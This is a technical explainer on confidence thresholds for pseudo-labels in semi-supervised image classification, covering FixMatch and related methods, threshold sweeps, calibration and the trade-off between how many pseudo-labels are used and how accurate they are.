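# Confidence thresholds for pseudo-labels in semi-supervised learning, and what carries over to training on a weaker model's labels

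## Pseudo-labels, confidence and the data they are tested on

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labeled examples and a larger set of unlabeled ones. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), place it halfway between supervised learning, where every example comes with its correct answer, and unsupervised learning, where none does. It is useful because photographs and text are cheap to collect in bulk, but people have to spend time labeling them, and medical scans need a doctor to label them.

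Suppose someone wants a classifier that tells cats from dogs and has 1,010 photographs, ten of them labeled, five for each animal. A classifier trained on those ten will be poor but not useless. One way to use the other 1,000 is to run the classifier on them and train on its guesses as if a person had supplied them. A label that a model assigns to an unlabeled example for use in training is called a pseudo-label. Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, and a confidence threshold is a rule for leaving out the ones most likely to be wrong.

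### Terms

The classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its confidence is the largest of these. If it gives one photograph cat 0.97 and dog 0.03, and another cat 0.55 and dog 0.45, its confidence is 0.97 for the first and 0.55 for the second. The threshold, written τ (tau), is the confidence a pseudo-label must reach to be used in training. At τ = 0.95, training uses the first photograph, labeled as a cat, and leaves out the second unless the classifier's confidence for it later reaches 0.95.

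A one-hot label puts probability 1 on a single class and 0 on the rest. A soft label keeps the model's probability for each class, here 0.97 and 0.03. Many papers use "pseudo-label" only for one-hot labels, but Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, use it for any probability vector that a model produces for an example.

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how far a model's output lies from a label. For a label p and an output q over the classes k it is

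H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

With a one-hot label, the sum has only one nonzero term, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the labeled class. If the label is "cat" and the output for cat is 0.60, the loss is about 0.51; at 0.99 it is about 0.01. The loss keeps falling as the output approaches 1, so training on a one-hot pseudo-label raises the model's confidence in that label whether or not the label is right. A soft label of 0.55 and 0.45 doesn't push the output toward certainty, because the loss is lowest when the output is also 0.55 and 0.45.

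This causes confirmation bias, a model's tendency to become more confident in its own mistakes by training on them. If the model labels a fluffy dog as a cat with 0.96 confidence and trains on that label, its confidence may rise to 0.99 in the next round, and similar dogs mislabeled as cats may then pass the threshold too. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe such cascading errors as a snowball effect in their survey *Self-Training*.

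Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 photographs with confidence 0.95 carry the right label, so a threshold of 0.95 keeps the error rate among accepted labels to about 5% or less. There is no reason to expect such calibration from a classifier trained on ten pictures. Amini and colleagues warn that a very high threshold relies too heavily on a confidence measure that the small labeled sample may have biased. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) demonstrated a mismatch between confidence and accuracy with a toy experiment in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points, with a loss that rewards confident predictions on unlabeled points. After 1,000 steps the network was extremely confident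 everywhere, although its boundary cut straight through the crescents.

Nearly every method also uses a moving average, a running estimate that keeps most of its old value and adds a little of each new batch: m ← βm + (1 − β)b, where b is the new batch's value and β is close to 1. If the estimate is 0.60, the new batch gives 0.80 and β is 0.9, the estimate moves to 0.62. Researchers use moving averages to steady noisy statistics, such as average confidence, and the labels themselves. Laine and Aila (2017), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, combined a network's predictions from different passes through the data and trained on the result. Mean Teacher, a related method, averages the network's parameters instead and takes its targets from the averaged network.

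### Why a model's own guesses can help

It is not obvious that training a classifier on its own labels should improve it. Chapelle and colleagues point out that if the inner learning method only minimizes the number of errors, self-generated labels have no effect on the solution, because the current classifier already agrees with all of them. The gain is usually explained by the cluster assumption, that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between classes should run through regions where data is sparse. In Chapelle and colleagues' example of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, an image exactly on the boundary would be something like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

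Unlabeled images show where the data is sparse. A loss that rewards confident predictions on those images pushes the decision boundary toward the sparse regions. When the clusters do not match the classes, this moves the boundary to the wrong place, and training with unlabeled data can then produce a worse classifier than training on the labeled examples alone.

Many current methods add consistency training as a second source of information. A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after a flip or a small shift, so the model's output should hardly change. In early versions, the model processed two randomly altered copies of an image, and a loss penalized the difference between the outputs. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) alters one copy lightly and the other heavily. The light copy is shifted by up to 12.5% in each direction and, on every test set except house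 numbers, flipped left to right half the time. If the model's confidence on this copy reaches τ, the top class becomes a one-hot pseudo-label. The algorithm then trains the model to give that label for the heavy copy, which it distorts with randomly chosen transformations and a blanked-out patch.

For the cat photograph, the model's output for cat on the light copy is 0.97. Training on that copy would give a loss of only 0.03, so the model would learn almost nothing from it. On the heavy copy the output may be 0.60, which gives a loss of 0.51. The method therefore takes the label from the light copy and trains the model on the heavy copy, where it has more to learn.

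The difference in augmentation strength matters a great deal. On a ten-class image set with 250 labels, Sohn and colleagues reached an error rate of 4.84% by generating pseudo-labels from weakly augmented images and training the model to predict them from strongly augmented versions. With weak augmentation for both steps, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. With strong augmentation for both, training diverged early.

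### From self-training to thresholds

Self-training, in which a machine is trained on its own answers, is about sixty years old. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a device for detecting a fixed but unknown pattern. When a teacher supplied the answers, the device converged to the optimal detector. An "untaught" version, which used its own output instead, did not converge to the optimum, but Scudder concluded that it would perform almost as well in any practical case.

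Statisticians came to the idea in a different way. In 1968 Hartley and Rao proposed considering every possible labeling of the unlabeled data and keeping the one under which the data was most likely. The number of labelings grows exponentially with the number of examples, so the procedure is feasible only for tiny samples. In 1975 McLachlan proposed a workable substitute, which was to fit a rule to the classified observations, use it to classify the others, refit on everything, and repeat. In a simulation, a single round gave a lower average risk than using the classified observations alone. Loog (2015), in *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification*, thinks McLachlan was probably the first to apply this loop, though Nagy and Shelton had described something close to it in 1966.

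The choice between one-hot and soft labels dates from the same years. Expectation maximization, a standard statistical technique for missing data, gives each unlabeled example a probability for every class, while McLachlan's loop assigns it a single class. Loog notes that both methods can get severely worse as unlabeled data accumulates, often because the chosen family of models cannot fit the data. Oliver and colleagues saw a similar effect in neural networks, where pseudo-labeling degraded slightly as they added more unlabeled digits.

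Yarowsky's 1995 paper, *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, used an explicit threshold when sorting 7,538 occurrences of the word "plant" into living things and factories. Yarowsky first used the seed words "life" and "manufacturing" to tag 82 and 106 of them, which left 98% untagged. He then trained a classifier on these examples, used it to tag the rest, and added an occurrence to the training set only if its probability exceeded the threshold. An occurrence whose probability later fell below the threshold went back to the untagged pool, so early mistakes could be undone. Yarowsky also randomly varied the threshold to help remove persistent errors. The best variant averaged 96.5% accuracy over twelve words. Supervised training averaged 96.1%, but without the document-level evidence that the best variant used.

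Lee (2013) introduced the name "pseudo-label" to deep learning in *Pseudo-Label*. Lee recomputed the label of every unlabeled image in a batch at each update of the network's weights and trained on all of them. To limit the effect of early, unreliable labels, Lee kept the weight on the unlabeled part of the loss at zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data), then raised it linearly to 3 by epoch 600. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error fell from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labels and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000.

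Lee's equations include no confidence threshold, but Oliver et al. and Sohn et al. both describe the method as keeping only pseudo-labels above a preset confidence. A result listed under "Pseudo-Label" in a later comparison may therefore come from a version with a threshold.

The thresholded variant helped only modestly by itself. With τ at 0.95 and 4,000 labels, Oliver and colleagues found that it reduced error on CIFAR-10 from 20.26% to 17.78%, the smallest improvement among the five semi-supervised methods they compared. Thresholds became central once researchers combined them with consistency training, first in a 2019 method called Unsupervised Data Augmentation and then in FixMatch. With 250 labels on the same images, Sohn and colleagues report an error of 49.78% for pseudo-labeling and 5.07% for FixMatch. By their description, both methods discard low-confidence guesses, so most of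 that gap comes from the altered copies used in consistency training rather than from the threshold.

### The test sets

Five image collections recur throughout this literature. Four are fully labeled, and researchers keep a few of the labels and discard the rest. The label budget is the number of labels they keep. The fifth collection, STL-10, comes with a large pool of unlabeled images.

| Test set | Contents | Label budgets in FixMatch | Labels per class |
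|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 40; 250; 4,000 | 4; 25; 400 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs in 100 classes | 400; 2,500; 10,000 | 4; 25; 100 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographed house numbers, ten classes | 40; 250; 1,000 | 4; 25; 100 |
| STL-10 | Photographs 96 pixels square, ten classes, 5,000 labeled and 100,000 unlabeled | 1,000 | 100 |
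| ImageNet | Large and varied photographs in 1,000 classes | 10% of the training set | roughly 128 |

"40 labels" means four per class on any of the ten-class datasets. On CIFAR-100, 40 labels would leave most classes without any examples, and four per class takes 400. ImageNet with 10% of its labels is a harder recognition task, but it has far more labels per class.

SVHN has about 73,000 images in its standard training and validation sets and another 531,131 in a supplement, which makes it convenient for studying very large unlabeled pools. The unlabeled part of STL-10 includes images that belong to none of its ten classes, so it is closer to what a practitioner would collect than CIFAR-10, where every unlabeled image belongs to one of the classes.

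Researchers pay most attention to the smallest label budgets because larger ones leave little room for improvement. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Kage and colleagues list an accuracy of 95.74% for FixMatch and 96.88% for the best semi-supervised method in their table, from 2025. But results vary more when there are fewer labels. Across five random draws of labeled images, the error of one FixMatch variant varied by about 3.35 points with 40 labels and by 0.33 with 250. With one label per class, Sohn and colleagues obtained accuracies from 48.58% to 85.32%. Much of that spread depended on which images were labeled. Ten highly typical examples gave a median accuracy of 78%, and ten outliers gave 10%, the same as random guessing. A difference of a point or two between threshold rules at 40 labels therefore means little unless it is measured over several draws.

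These experiments also use labels that the official count leaves out. Researchers tune settings, including τ, on a validation set, a separate collection of labeled images. On SVHN that set holds about 7,000 images, while the model officially trains on 1,000 labels. Anyone who really had those 7,000 labels would train on them. Oliver and colleagues calculate how many validation images careful tuning would require. With n images, the probability that the measured error lies within p of the true error is greater than 1 − 2exp(−2np²), so 95% confidence of being within one percentage point requires nearly 20,000 labeled images. The bound is cautious, but it makes a threshold that works unchanged across data sets more useful than one that needs tuning on each.

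### What a threshold rule has to settle

Someone with the 1,000 unlabeled photographs of cats and dogs has to decide which guesses to train on, when, and with what weight. A strict threshold of 0.95 may exclude most of the photographs early in training, and perhaps nearly all the dogs if cats are easier to classify. A lower threshold includes more photographs but also more wrong labels. The photograph with a confidence of 0.55 could be left out until later, given a reduced weight, or used only to teach the classes that the classifier can safely rule out, such as "horse" if there were more than two animals.

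Whether a photograph that fails the threshold can pass later depends partly on the labeler, the model that produces the pseudo-labels. In the methods above, the labeler is the model in training or an average of its recent versions, so its confidence in a photograph can rise as training continues. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable student learns from the labels of a less capable supervisor. If that supervisor is frozen, its predictions do not change while the student trains, so its confidence will not rise.

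## Choosing one fixed threshold

The simplest rule uses one threshold, τ, for every class throughout training. FixMatch is the standard example, and many later rules modify it. Its default of 0.95 does well on datasets of small photographs with few classes. But the published experiments give little reason to prefer it to 0.9 or 0.99, and researchers have used values as low as 0.5 on other data.

### FixMatch step by step

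Each step of FixMatch takes a batch of B labeled images and a batch of μB unlabeled ones. Sohn and colleagues set B to 64 and μ to 7, which gives 448 unlabeled images. They also put the labeled images into the unlabeled pool, with their labels removed. A step then runs as follows:

1. The model classifies a lightly altered copy of each labeled image, and the algorithm compares the outputs with the true labels.
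2. The model classifies a lightly altered copy of each unlabeled image.
3. If its confidence reaches τ, its top class becomes the pseudo-label. If not, the image contributes nothing in this step.
4. The model classifies a heavily distorted copy of each accepted image, and the algorithm compares the output with the pseudo-label.
5. The algorithm adds the two losses and updates the model.

Write p(x) for the model's output on an image x, α for the light alteration and A for the heavy one. The loss on labeled images x with true labels y is the ordinary average cross-entropy:

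ℓₛ = (1/B) Σ H(y, p(α(x)))

For an unlabeled image u, let q = p(α(u)) be the output on the light copy and q̂ the one-hot label for its top class. The unlabeled loss is

ℓᵤ = (1/μB) Σ 1[max(q) ≥ τ] · H(q̂, p(A(u)))

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise, so it drops every image below the threshold from the loss. The total loss is ℓₛ + λᵤℓᵤ, with the weight λᵤ set to 1. Training lasts 2²⁰ steps, a little over a million. At 448 images a step, each of the roughly 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 comes up about 9,000 times, so an image that fails the threshold early has many more chances to pass.

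The unlabeled loss is divided by the full batch size, μB, not by the number of accepted images. If only 45 of the 448 images pass, the term has about a tenth of the weight it would have if all of them passed with the same average loss. If an implementation averaged over only the accepted images, a single accepted image could determine the whole term early in training, whether its pseudo-label was right or wrong.

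### Does a fixed threshold give a curriculum for free?

Earlier methods usually raised the weight of the unlabeled loss ℓᵤ gradually, as Lee did over several hundred epochs. Sohn and colleagues found this unnecessary. They suggest that a model rarely reaches 0.95 confidence early in training, so ℓᵤ starts small and grows as predictions become more confident. On this view, the threshold creates a curriculum, an ordering of training material from easy to hard, without a separate schedule.

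The explanation is plausible, but the curriculum a fixed threshold produces can be slow. In *FlexMatch*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) object that a fixed threshold ignores much of the unlabeled data early in training and treats all classes alike, even though some are harder to learn. After 200,000 steps of their CIFAR-10 run, FixMatch had reached only 56.35% accuracy, with half the classes still poorly learned. A version with per-class thresholds had reached 94.29%. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) derives a similar delay in a mathematical model of training, where a network with a fixed threshold takes much longer than one with an adaptive threshold to start learning the features it has missed.

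### The threshold sweep

Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch at eight thresholds on CIFAR-10, using one set of 250 labels. They produced the heavy distortions with CTAugment, which adjusts the strength of each transformation during training. The utilization and impurity values are from the end of training.

| Threshold τ | Test error (%) | Utilization (%) | Impurity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.40 | 100.00 | 6.39 |
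| 0.50 | 5.87 | 100.00 | 5.40 |
| 0.75 | 5.09 | 99.82 | 5.35 |
| 0.85 | 5.12 | 99.31 | 4.32 |
| 0.90 | 4.90 | 99.21 | 3.85 |
| 0.95 | 4.84 | 98.13 | 3.47 |
| 0.97 | 5.00 | 96.35 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 5.05 | 92.14 | 2.06 |

Sohn and colleagues originally reported utilization under the heading "mask rate", which they describe as the number of examples masked out, although their formula counts the examples that pass. *MarginMatch* (2023), a later method that adds a second filter, uses "mask rate" for the share left out. A mask rate of 98% can therefore mean that training uses 98% of the examples or only 2%.

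Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. Their results for thresholds up to 0.95 are consistent with this. As the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.95, utilization falls by less than two points, impurity drops by almost half, and the error falls by 1.56 points. Raising the threshold further to 0.99 reduces impurity to 2.06% but slightly increases the error, which suggests that quality is not all that matters.

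Impurity is also partly a result of good training, so it can't be treated simply as the cause. At τ = 0.25 the final model accepts every image, so impurity equals the model's error on the unlabeled data, which is why 6.39% and 6.40% are nearly identical. The final models at 0.25 and 0.50 both accept everything, yet their test errors differ by half a point. Either the stricter threshold helped earlier in training, when it still excluded some images, or the difference is chance, and we can't tell which from figures taken at the end of training.

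The sweep is also a weak test of quantity, since even the strictest threshold ends up using 92% of the images. In *Barely-Supervised Learning*, Lucas, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2021) ran FixMatch on the harder STL-10 photographs, where stricter thresholds reduced accuracy. With 40 labels, it fell from 35.8% at τ = 0.95 to 33.9% at 0.98 and 28.4% at 0.995. The spread over four runs was between 4.5 and 6.2 points, so only the larger drop is convincing. With 80 labels, the decline from 0.95 to 0.995 was less than two points. They tested nothing below 0.95, so the best threshold on this data may be lower than that. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained about 64% from FixMatch with 40 labels and τ = 0.95, counting the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) in each run, so absolute accuracy also depends heavily on the implementation.

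How much a strict threshold hurts accuracy also depends on what happens to the rejected images. Lucas and colleagues built a variant that still uses them, by training the model to assign two altered copies of an image to the same cluster. Its accuracy with 40 labels rose from 61.8% at a threshold of 0.95 to 64.2% at 0.98, and was 64.1% at 0.995.

### How much the exact value matters

On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the error stays between 4.84% and 5.05% for every threshold from 0.90 to 0.99. That difference is 21 images in a test set of 10,000, and the results for 0.90 and 0.95 differ by only six images. The 0.21-point range is smaller than the 0.33 points by which the default setting's error varied between draws of the labels.

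That comparison somewhat overstates the noise in the sweep, because every threshold in the sweep used the same labels. Random seeds still add noise. With one fixed set of 40 labels, five FixMatch runs that differed only in the seed ended with error rates between 5.46% and 13.32%. The noise is probably much smaller with 250 labels, where Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a spread of 0.05 points over three runs, though they too used each run's best checkpoint. There may be a small real difference between 0.95 and 0.99, but one run at each value is too little to establish it.

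The gap between 0.25 and 0.95 is easier to believe, and how much it matters depends on the comparison. Training on the labeled data alone, with the same kind of distortion, gave an average error of 41.92%. Adding unlabeled data with almost no filter reduced the error to 6.40%, and using the best threshold reduced it to 4.84%. So about 35 of the 37 points of improvement came without much help from the threshold. But the nearly unfiltered model makes about a third more mistakes than the best one, which would matter to someone who needs a very accurate classifier.

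A low threshold can do more damage when classes differ in size. *ABC* (2021), which proposes a method for imbalanced data, tests several thresholds on a version of CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size. Validation accuracy was highest at a threshold of 0.95, at 82.3%, and fell to 79.0% at 0.7 and 78.9% at 1. Training was also unstable at the lowest threshold, where accuracy over the last 50 epochs had a standard deviation of 5.76 points, compared with 0.2 at 0.95.

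### Thresholds other than 0.95

FixMatch and its predecessor Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA) used several different values, even within the same paper.

| Method and data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| FixMatch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10 | 0.95 |
| FixMatch on ImageNet, 10% of labels | 0.7 |
| FixMatch on ImageNet, 1% of labels, with distribution alignment | 0.9 |
| FixMatch on CIFAR-10, with adversarial noise in place of image distortions | 0.5 |
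| UDA on CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.8 |
| UDA on ImageNet, 10% of labels | 0.5 |

A likely reason for the lower ImageNet thresholds is that a model choosing among 1,000 classes spreads its probability more widely and seldom reaches 0.95. But Sohn and colleagues changed more than the threshold. With 10% of the ImageNet labels, they also raised the weight of the unlabeled loss from 1 to 10. With 1%, FixMatch did not train well until they added distribution alignment, which pulls the predicted class frequencies toward those of the labeled set.

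The best threshold also varies in tasks other than classifying whole images. *UniMatch V2* (2024) tests five thresholds from 0 to 0.98 for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. The tests cover eight settings, two on each of four data sets. A threshold of 0.95 was best in four settings. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the best was 0, which means no filtering.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned large pretrained vision models on six data sets and set τ to 0, accepting every pseudo-label, to avoid having to choose a threshold. To make the labels more reliable, they had several differently trained models vote on each image and used the vote shares as a soft label. Across four combinations of pretrained model and fine-tuning method, this averaged between 60.5% and 61.5% accuracy, against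 51.6% to 56.0% for fine-tuning on the labelled images alone. When a single model supplied the pseudo-labels, accepting all of them raised the average in two of the combinations and lowered it in the other two. Voting seems to have taken the place of a threshold.

### Sharpened labels and strong augmentation

UDA differs from FixMatch in the form of its labels as well as in its threshold. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, keep a soft label but sharpen it, which moves probability toward the top class. If z is the model's raw score for a class, the sharpened probability is

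exp(z/T) / Σ exp(z′/T)

where the sum runs over all classes and T is a setting called the temperature. They used T = 0.4. With two classes, a prediction of 0.80 and 0.20 becomes about 0.97 and 0.03. The threshold applies to the original 0.80, so an image can barely pass and still produce a nearly certain label.

This arithmetic also suggests why sharpening has little effect when the threshold is strict. A two-class prediction that passes at 0.95 sharpens to more than 0.999, which is almost the same as FixMatch's one-hot label. Sohn and colleagues varied T and τ together and found that sharpening made no significant difference to performance once a confidence threshold was in place. They kept one-hot labels, which don't require choosing T.

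Zhang, Wang and colleagues later ran UDA with a threshold of 0.8 and FixMatch with 0.95 in the same codebase. UDA's error was 46.39% and FixMatch's was 46.42% on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, and 4.29% and 4.21% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. UDA did worse on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, at 10.62% against 7.47%, but its results there varied by 3.75 points. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95 can therefore lead to almost the same error, at least when the form of the label also changes.

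Error rates can differ more between implementations of the same method than across the whole threshold sweep. For UDA on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the reported error is 5.43% (Xie and colleagues), 5.16% (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) or 8.82% (Sohn and colleagues). Comparing thresholds from separate papers is therefore nearly useless.

A threshold also cannot make up for weak augmentation. Xie and colleagues trained UDA with 4,000 labels and compared three kinds of augmentation. The error was 10.94% with cropping and flipping, 5.43% with blanking out a patch of the image, and 4.32% with a random mix of stronger transformations. In FixMatch, training without patch blanking raised the error from 4.84% to 6.15%, nearly as much as lowering τ to 0.25 did. When Sohn and colleagues generated the pseudo-labels from unaltered images, the model overfitted to its own pseudo-labels.

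Pseudo-labeling without strong augmentation can be worse than ignoring the unlabeled data. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues' pseudo-labeling baseline had an error rate near 50%, while a model trained with strong augmentation on the 250 labels alone had an error rate of 39.12%.

### Setting τ in practice

The first model to train should use only the labeled examples, with the same network and the same strong augmentation. Without it, nobody can tell whether the pseudo-labels help. In the experiments by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, FixMatch had lower average accuracy than labels-only fine-tuning for every combination of pretrained model and fine-tuning method. Where the gap was largest, FixMatch averaged 47.6% and labels-only fine-tuning averaged 56.0%.

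The next step is to take the optimizer and regularization settings from a published run on similar data, because mistakes there raise the error far more than a slightly wrong τ. Sohn and colleagues found that setting weight decay, a penalty on large weights, wrong by a factor of ten could raise the error by ten percentage points or more. Raising the optimizer's momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the error from 4.84% to 21.97%.

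For a network trained from scratch on small images with around ten classes, 0.95 is a reasonable first value. With hundreds of classes, 0.7 is a better start. During the run it helps to record the following:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Needs held-out labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | Share of each unlabeled batch that reaches τ | No |
| Accepted labels by class | Number of accepted pseudo-labels for each predicted class | No |
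| Impurity | Share of wrong labels among held-out images that reach τ | Yes |
| Error | Share of wrong predictions on all held-out images, also for the labels-only model | Yes |

If utilization stays near zero for a long time, the threshold is too strict for this model and should come down. If utilization climbs to nearly 100% while held-out error stays high, the model is confident in wrong answers, and a higher threshold or stronger augmentation is worth trying. If the real classes are about equal in size but some get far more accepted labels than others, the single threshold is too strict for some classes or too lenient for others.

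When there are enough held-out labels to compare thresholds, a few widely spaced values, such as 0, 0.7 and 0.95, will do. Each value should be run with the same sets of labeled examples and several random seeds. Searching between 0.90 and 0.99 is rarely worth the computation.

Most people with 40 labels have no such held-out set. Even if they found 40 more labeled images that pass the threshold, and every pseudo-label among them was right, the true impurity could still be as high as 7.5%, which is above every impurity in the CIFAR-10 sweep. The 7.5% comes from a common approximation that puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval at 3 divided by the number of cases.

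Comparing two models on the same held-out images is easier than estimating the error of each, but Oliver and colleagues found that even the comparison fails when the held-out set is very small. With 1,000 labeled house-number images for training and 100 for validation, the noise in the measured differences between methods was larger than the differences themselves.

Tuning can still be worthwhile when its effects are larger. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) found that tuning raised each algorithm's test accuracy by much more than one point on a set of tissue images and two points on a set of pathology images. Those gains came from tuning in general, so they provide little evidence about τ in particular.

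*DMT* (2020), another semi-supervised method, used only 200 validation images. To get more information from them, it scored each correct answer by the probability the model gave to the right class, instead of counting it as 1, as is usual. This distinguishes between models that get the same number of images right. However, it is risky for choosing τ, because a threshold that only makes the model more confident can raise the score without correcting any mistakes.

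Zhang, Mai and colleagues chose settings without validation labels. They computed seven scores from each model's features and outputs on unlabeled images, ranked the candidate settings by each score, and picked the setting with the best average rank. On average, the chosen model was 2.6 points less accurate than the best one available, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. Using only the best single score gave an average gap of 2.8 points, while using only the worst gave 12.0, which is worse than choosing at random. The method is accurate enough to avoid a disastrous setting, but far too coarse to choose between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95.

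Without labels, there is also no reliable way to decide when to stop training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw FixMatch begin to overfit after 900,000 steps on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels. Their main results use the best checkpoint of each run, which a practitioner could identify only with labeled data. For UDA on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, the average error was 10.62% using each run's best checkpoint and 10.96% using the median of its last 20 checkpoints.

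## How a threshold trades the number of labels against their accuracy

In the FixMatch sweep, a higher τ meant fewer pseudo-labels and a smaller share of wrong ones. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, defined both effects in a way that also covers rules without a sharp cutoff. They give each unlabeled example i a weight λᵢ in the loss, between 0 and some maximum. For N unlabeled examples:

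quantity = (1/N) Σ λᵢ

quality = Σ λᵢ · 1[pseudo-label i is right] / Σ λᵢ

Quantity is the average weight, and dividing it by the maximum weight gives the utilization. Quality is the share of the total weight that falls on correct labels, so it equals 1 minus the impurity. (Chen and colleagues' wording describes quality as an error, but their formula counts correct labels.)

A threshold is a step function that gives a label a weight of 0 if its confidence is below τ and the maximum weight otherwise. Suppose a classifier labels four photographs with confidence 0.99, 0.96, 0.80 and 0.55, and only the last label is wrong. With a maximum weight of 1, a threshold of 0.95 gives a quantity (the average weight) of 0.5 and a quality (the share of the total weight on correct labels) of 1. Accepting all four labels raises the quantity to 1 but lowers the quality to 0.75. Weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1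 give a quantity of 0.65 and a quality of 0.96.

Chen and colleagues' formulas allow exceptions to the trade-off they describe, in which either quantity or quality must fall when the other rises. Raising the weight of every pseudo-label together, as Lee did, increases quantity and leaves quality unchanged. Raising τ improves quality only if the labels it removes are wrong more often than the ones it keeps, which isn't the case when a model is most confident in its mistakes. Both measures can also rise as the model improves.

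The trade-off can still be severe at a given point in training. Chen and colleagues trained a small network on points arranged in two crescents, with only four points labeled. FixMatch's fixed threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. FlexMatch, with its lower per-class thresholds, used many more, but about 16% of the pseudo-labels it used were wrong.

### Two overlapping classes

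Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, calculated the number of accepted labels exactly for a simple case. Suppose a single number x describes each photograph. Cats scatter around μ₁ and dogs around a larger value μ₂, in bell curves with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and there are as many cats as dogs. The classifier's probability for "dog" is

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2)))

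Here β is the steepness of the curve, and has nothing to do with the β in a moving average. At the midpoint between the two means, the classifier gives each animal a probability of 0.5. The larger β is, the faster its confidence grows with distance from the midpoint. It labels a photograph "dog" if s(x) is above τ, "cat" if s(x) is below 1 − τ, and otherwise leaves it out. Solving for x shows that a photograph passes if it lies more than a distance c from the midpoint, where

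c = (1/β) ln(τ/(1 − τ))

Let h be half the distance between the means, and Φ(z) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The theorem is then

P(labeled dog) = ½Φ((h − c)/σ₂) + ½Φ((−h − c)/σ₁)

P(labeled cat) = ½Φ((h − c)/σ₁) + ½Φ((−h − c)/σ₂)

In each line the first term counts correct labels and the second counts wrong ones.

If the means are −1 and +1 and both standard deviations are 1, the share of photographs accepted is Φ(1 − c) + Φ(−1 − c), where the second term is the share labelled wrongly. With τ = 0.95 and β = 2, c is 1.47. The classifier then labels 31.8% of all photographs correctly and 0.7% wrongly, so it accepts 32.5%, and 2.1% of the accepted labels are wrong. Results for other settings follow.

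| Steepness β | Threshold τ | Cutoff c | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | True chance of being right at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.6% | 0.15% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 32.5% | 2.1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 64.5% | 6.4% | 81% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 59.3% | 5.5% | 84% |
| Any | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 15.9% | 50% |

The calibrated steepness is 2, because the true odds that a photograph at x shows a dog are exp(2x). Even at that steepness, the accepted labels are 97.9% correct rather than 95%, because most of the accepted photographs lie well beyond the cutoff.

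### The same threshold at different levels of confidence

The three classifiers with τ = 0.95 in the table have the same decision boundary, so they label every photograph identically and differ only in confidence. At β = 1 the classifier is underconfident, and a label with confidence 0.95 has a 99.7% chance of being correct. It labels 841 of 1,000 photographs correctly, but only 26 pass the threshold. At β = 4 it is overconfident, and a label with confidence 0.95 has an 81% chance of being correct. Of the 1,000 photographs, 645 pass the threshold, about 41 of them with the wrong label.

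In this model, τ and β matter only through the cutoff c, so lowering τ has the same effect as raising β. To keep accepting 32.5% of the photographs, τ must be 0.81 at β = 1, 0.95 at β = 2 and 0.997 at β = 4. Wang and colleagues expect β to grow during training, and conclude that the threshold should start low and rise with it. Their FreeMatch algorithm does this by tying the threshold to the model's average confidence.

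β can grow without the classifier learning anything. Oymak and Gulcu (2020) prove in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* that multiplying all of a model's raw scores by an ever larger constant is enough to push its self-training loss toward zero, even though this changes none of its labels. Penalizing large weights or stopping training early can limit this growth.

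The argument for a low starting threshold also assumes that β is small at first. Work on segmentation suggests that a model trained on few labels can be overconfident instead. *When Confidence Fails* (2025) found that, with less labeled data, threshold-based methods accepted pseudo-labels more freely and the number of false ones rose sharply. *CoVar* (2026) measured pseudo-label accuracy at different thresholds on the PASCAL VOC photographs and found that predictions above 0.95 were still overconfident. Its comparison of the accuracy of all accepted labels with τ understates the overconfidence, because a calibrated model's accuracy would be above τ, as it is for the model with β = 2.

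### Classes that differ in spread or overlap

With equal standard deviations, the classifier accepts as many cats as dogs. Unequal ones upset the balance. Suppose the dogs look much alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the cats still have 1. At β = 2 the theorem gives:

| Threshold τ | Labeled dog | Labeled cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| 0.88 | 26.3% | 25.1% |
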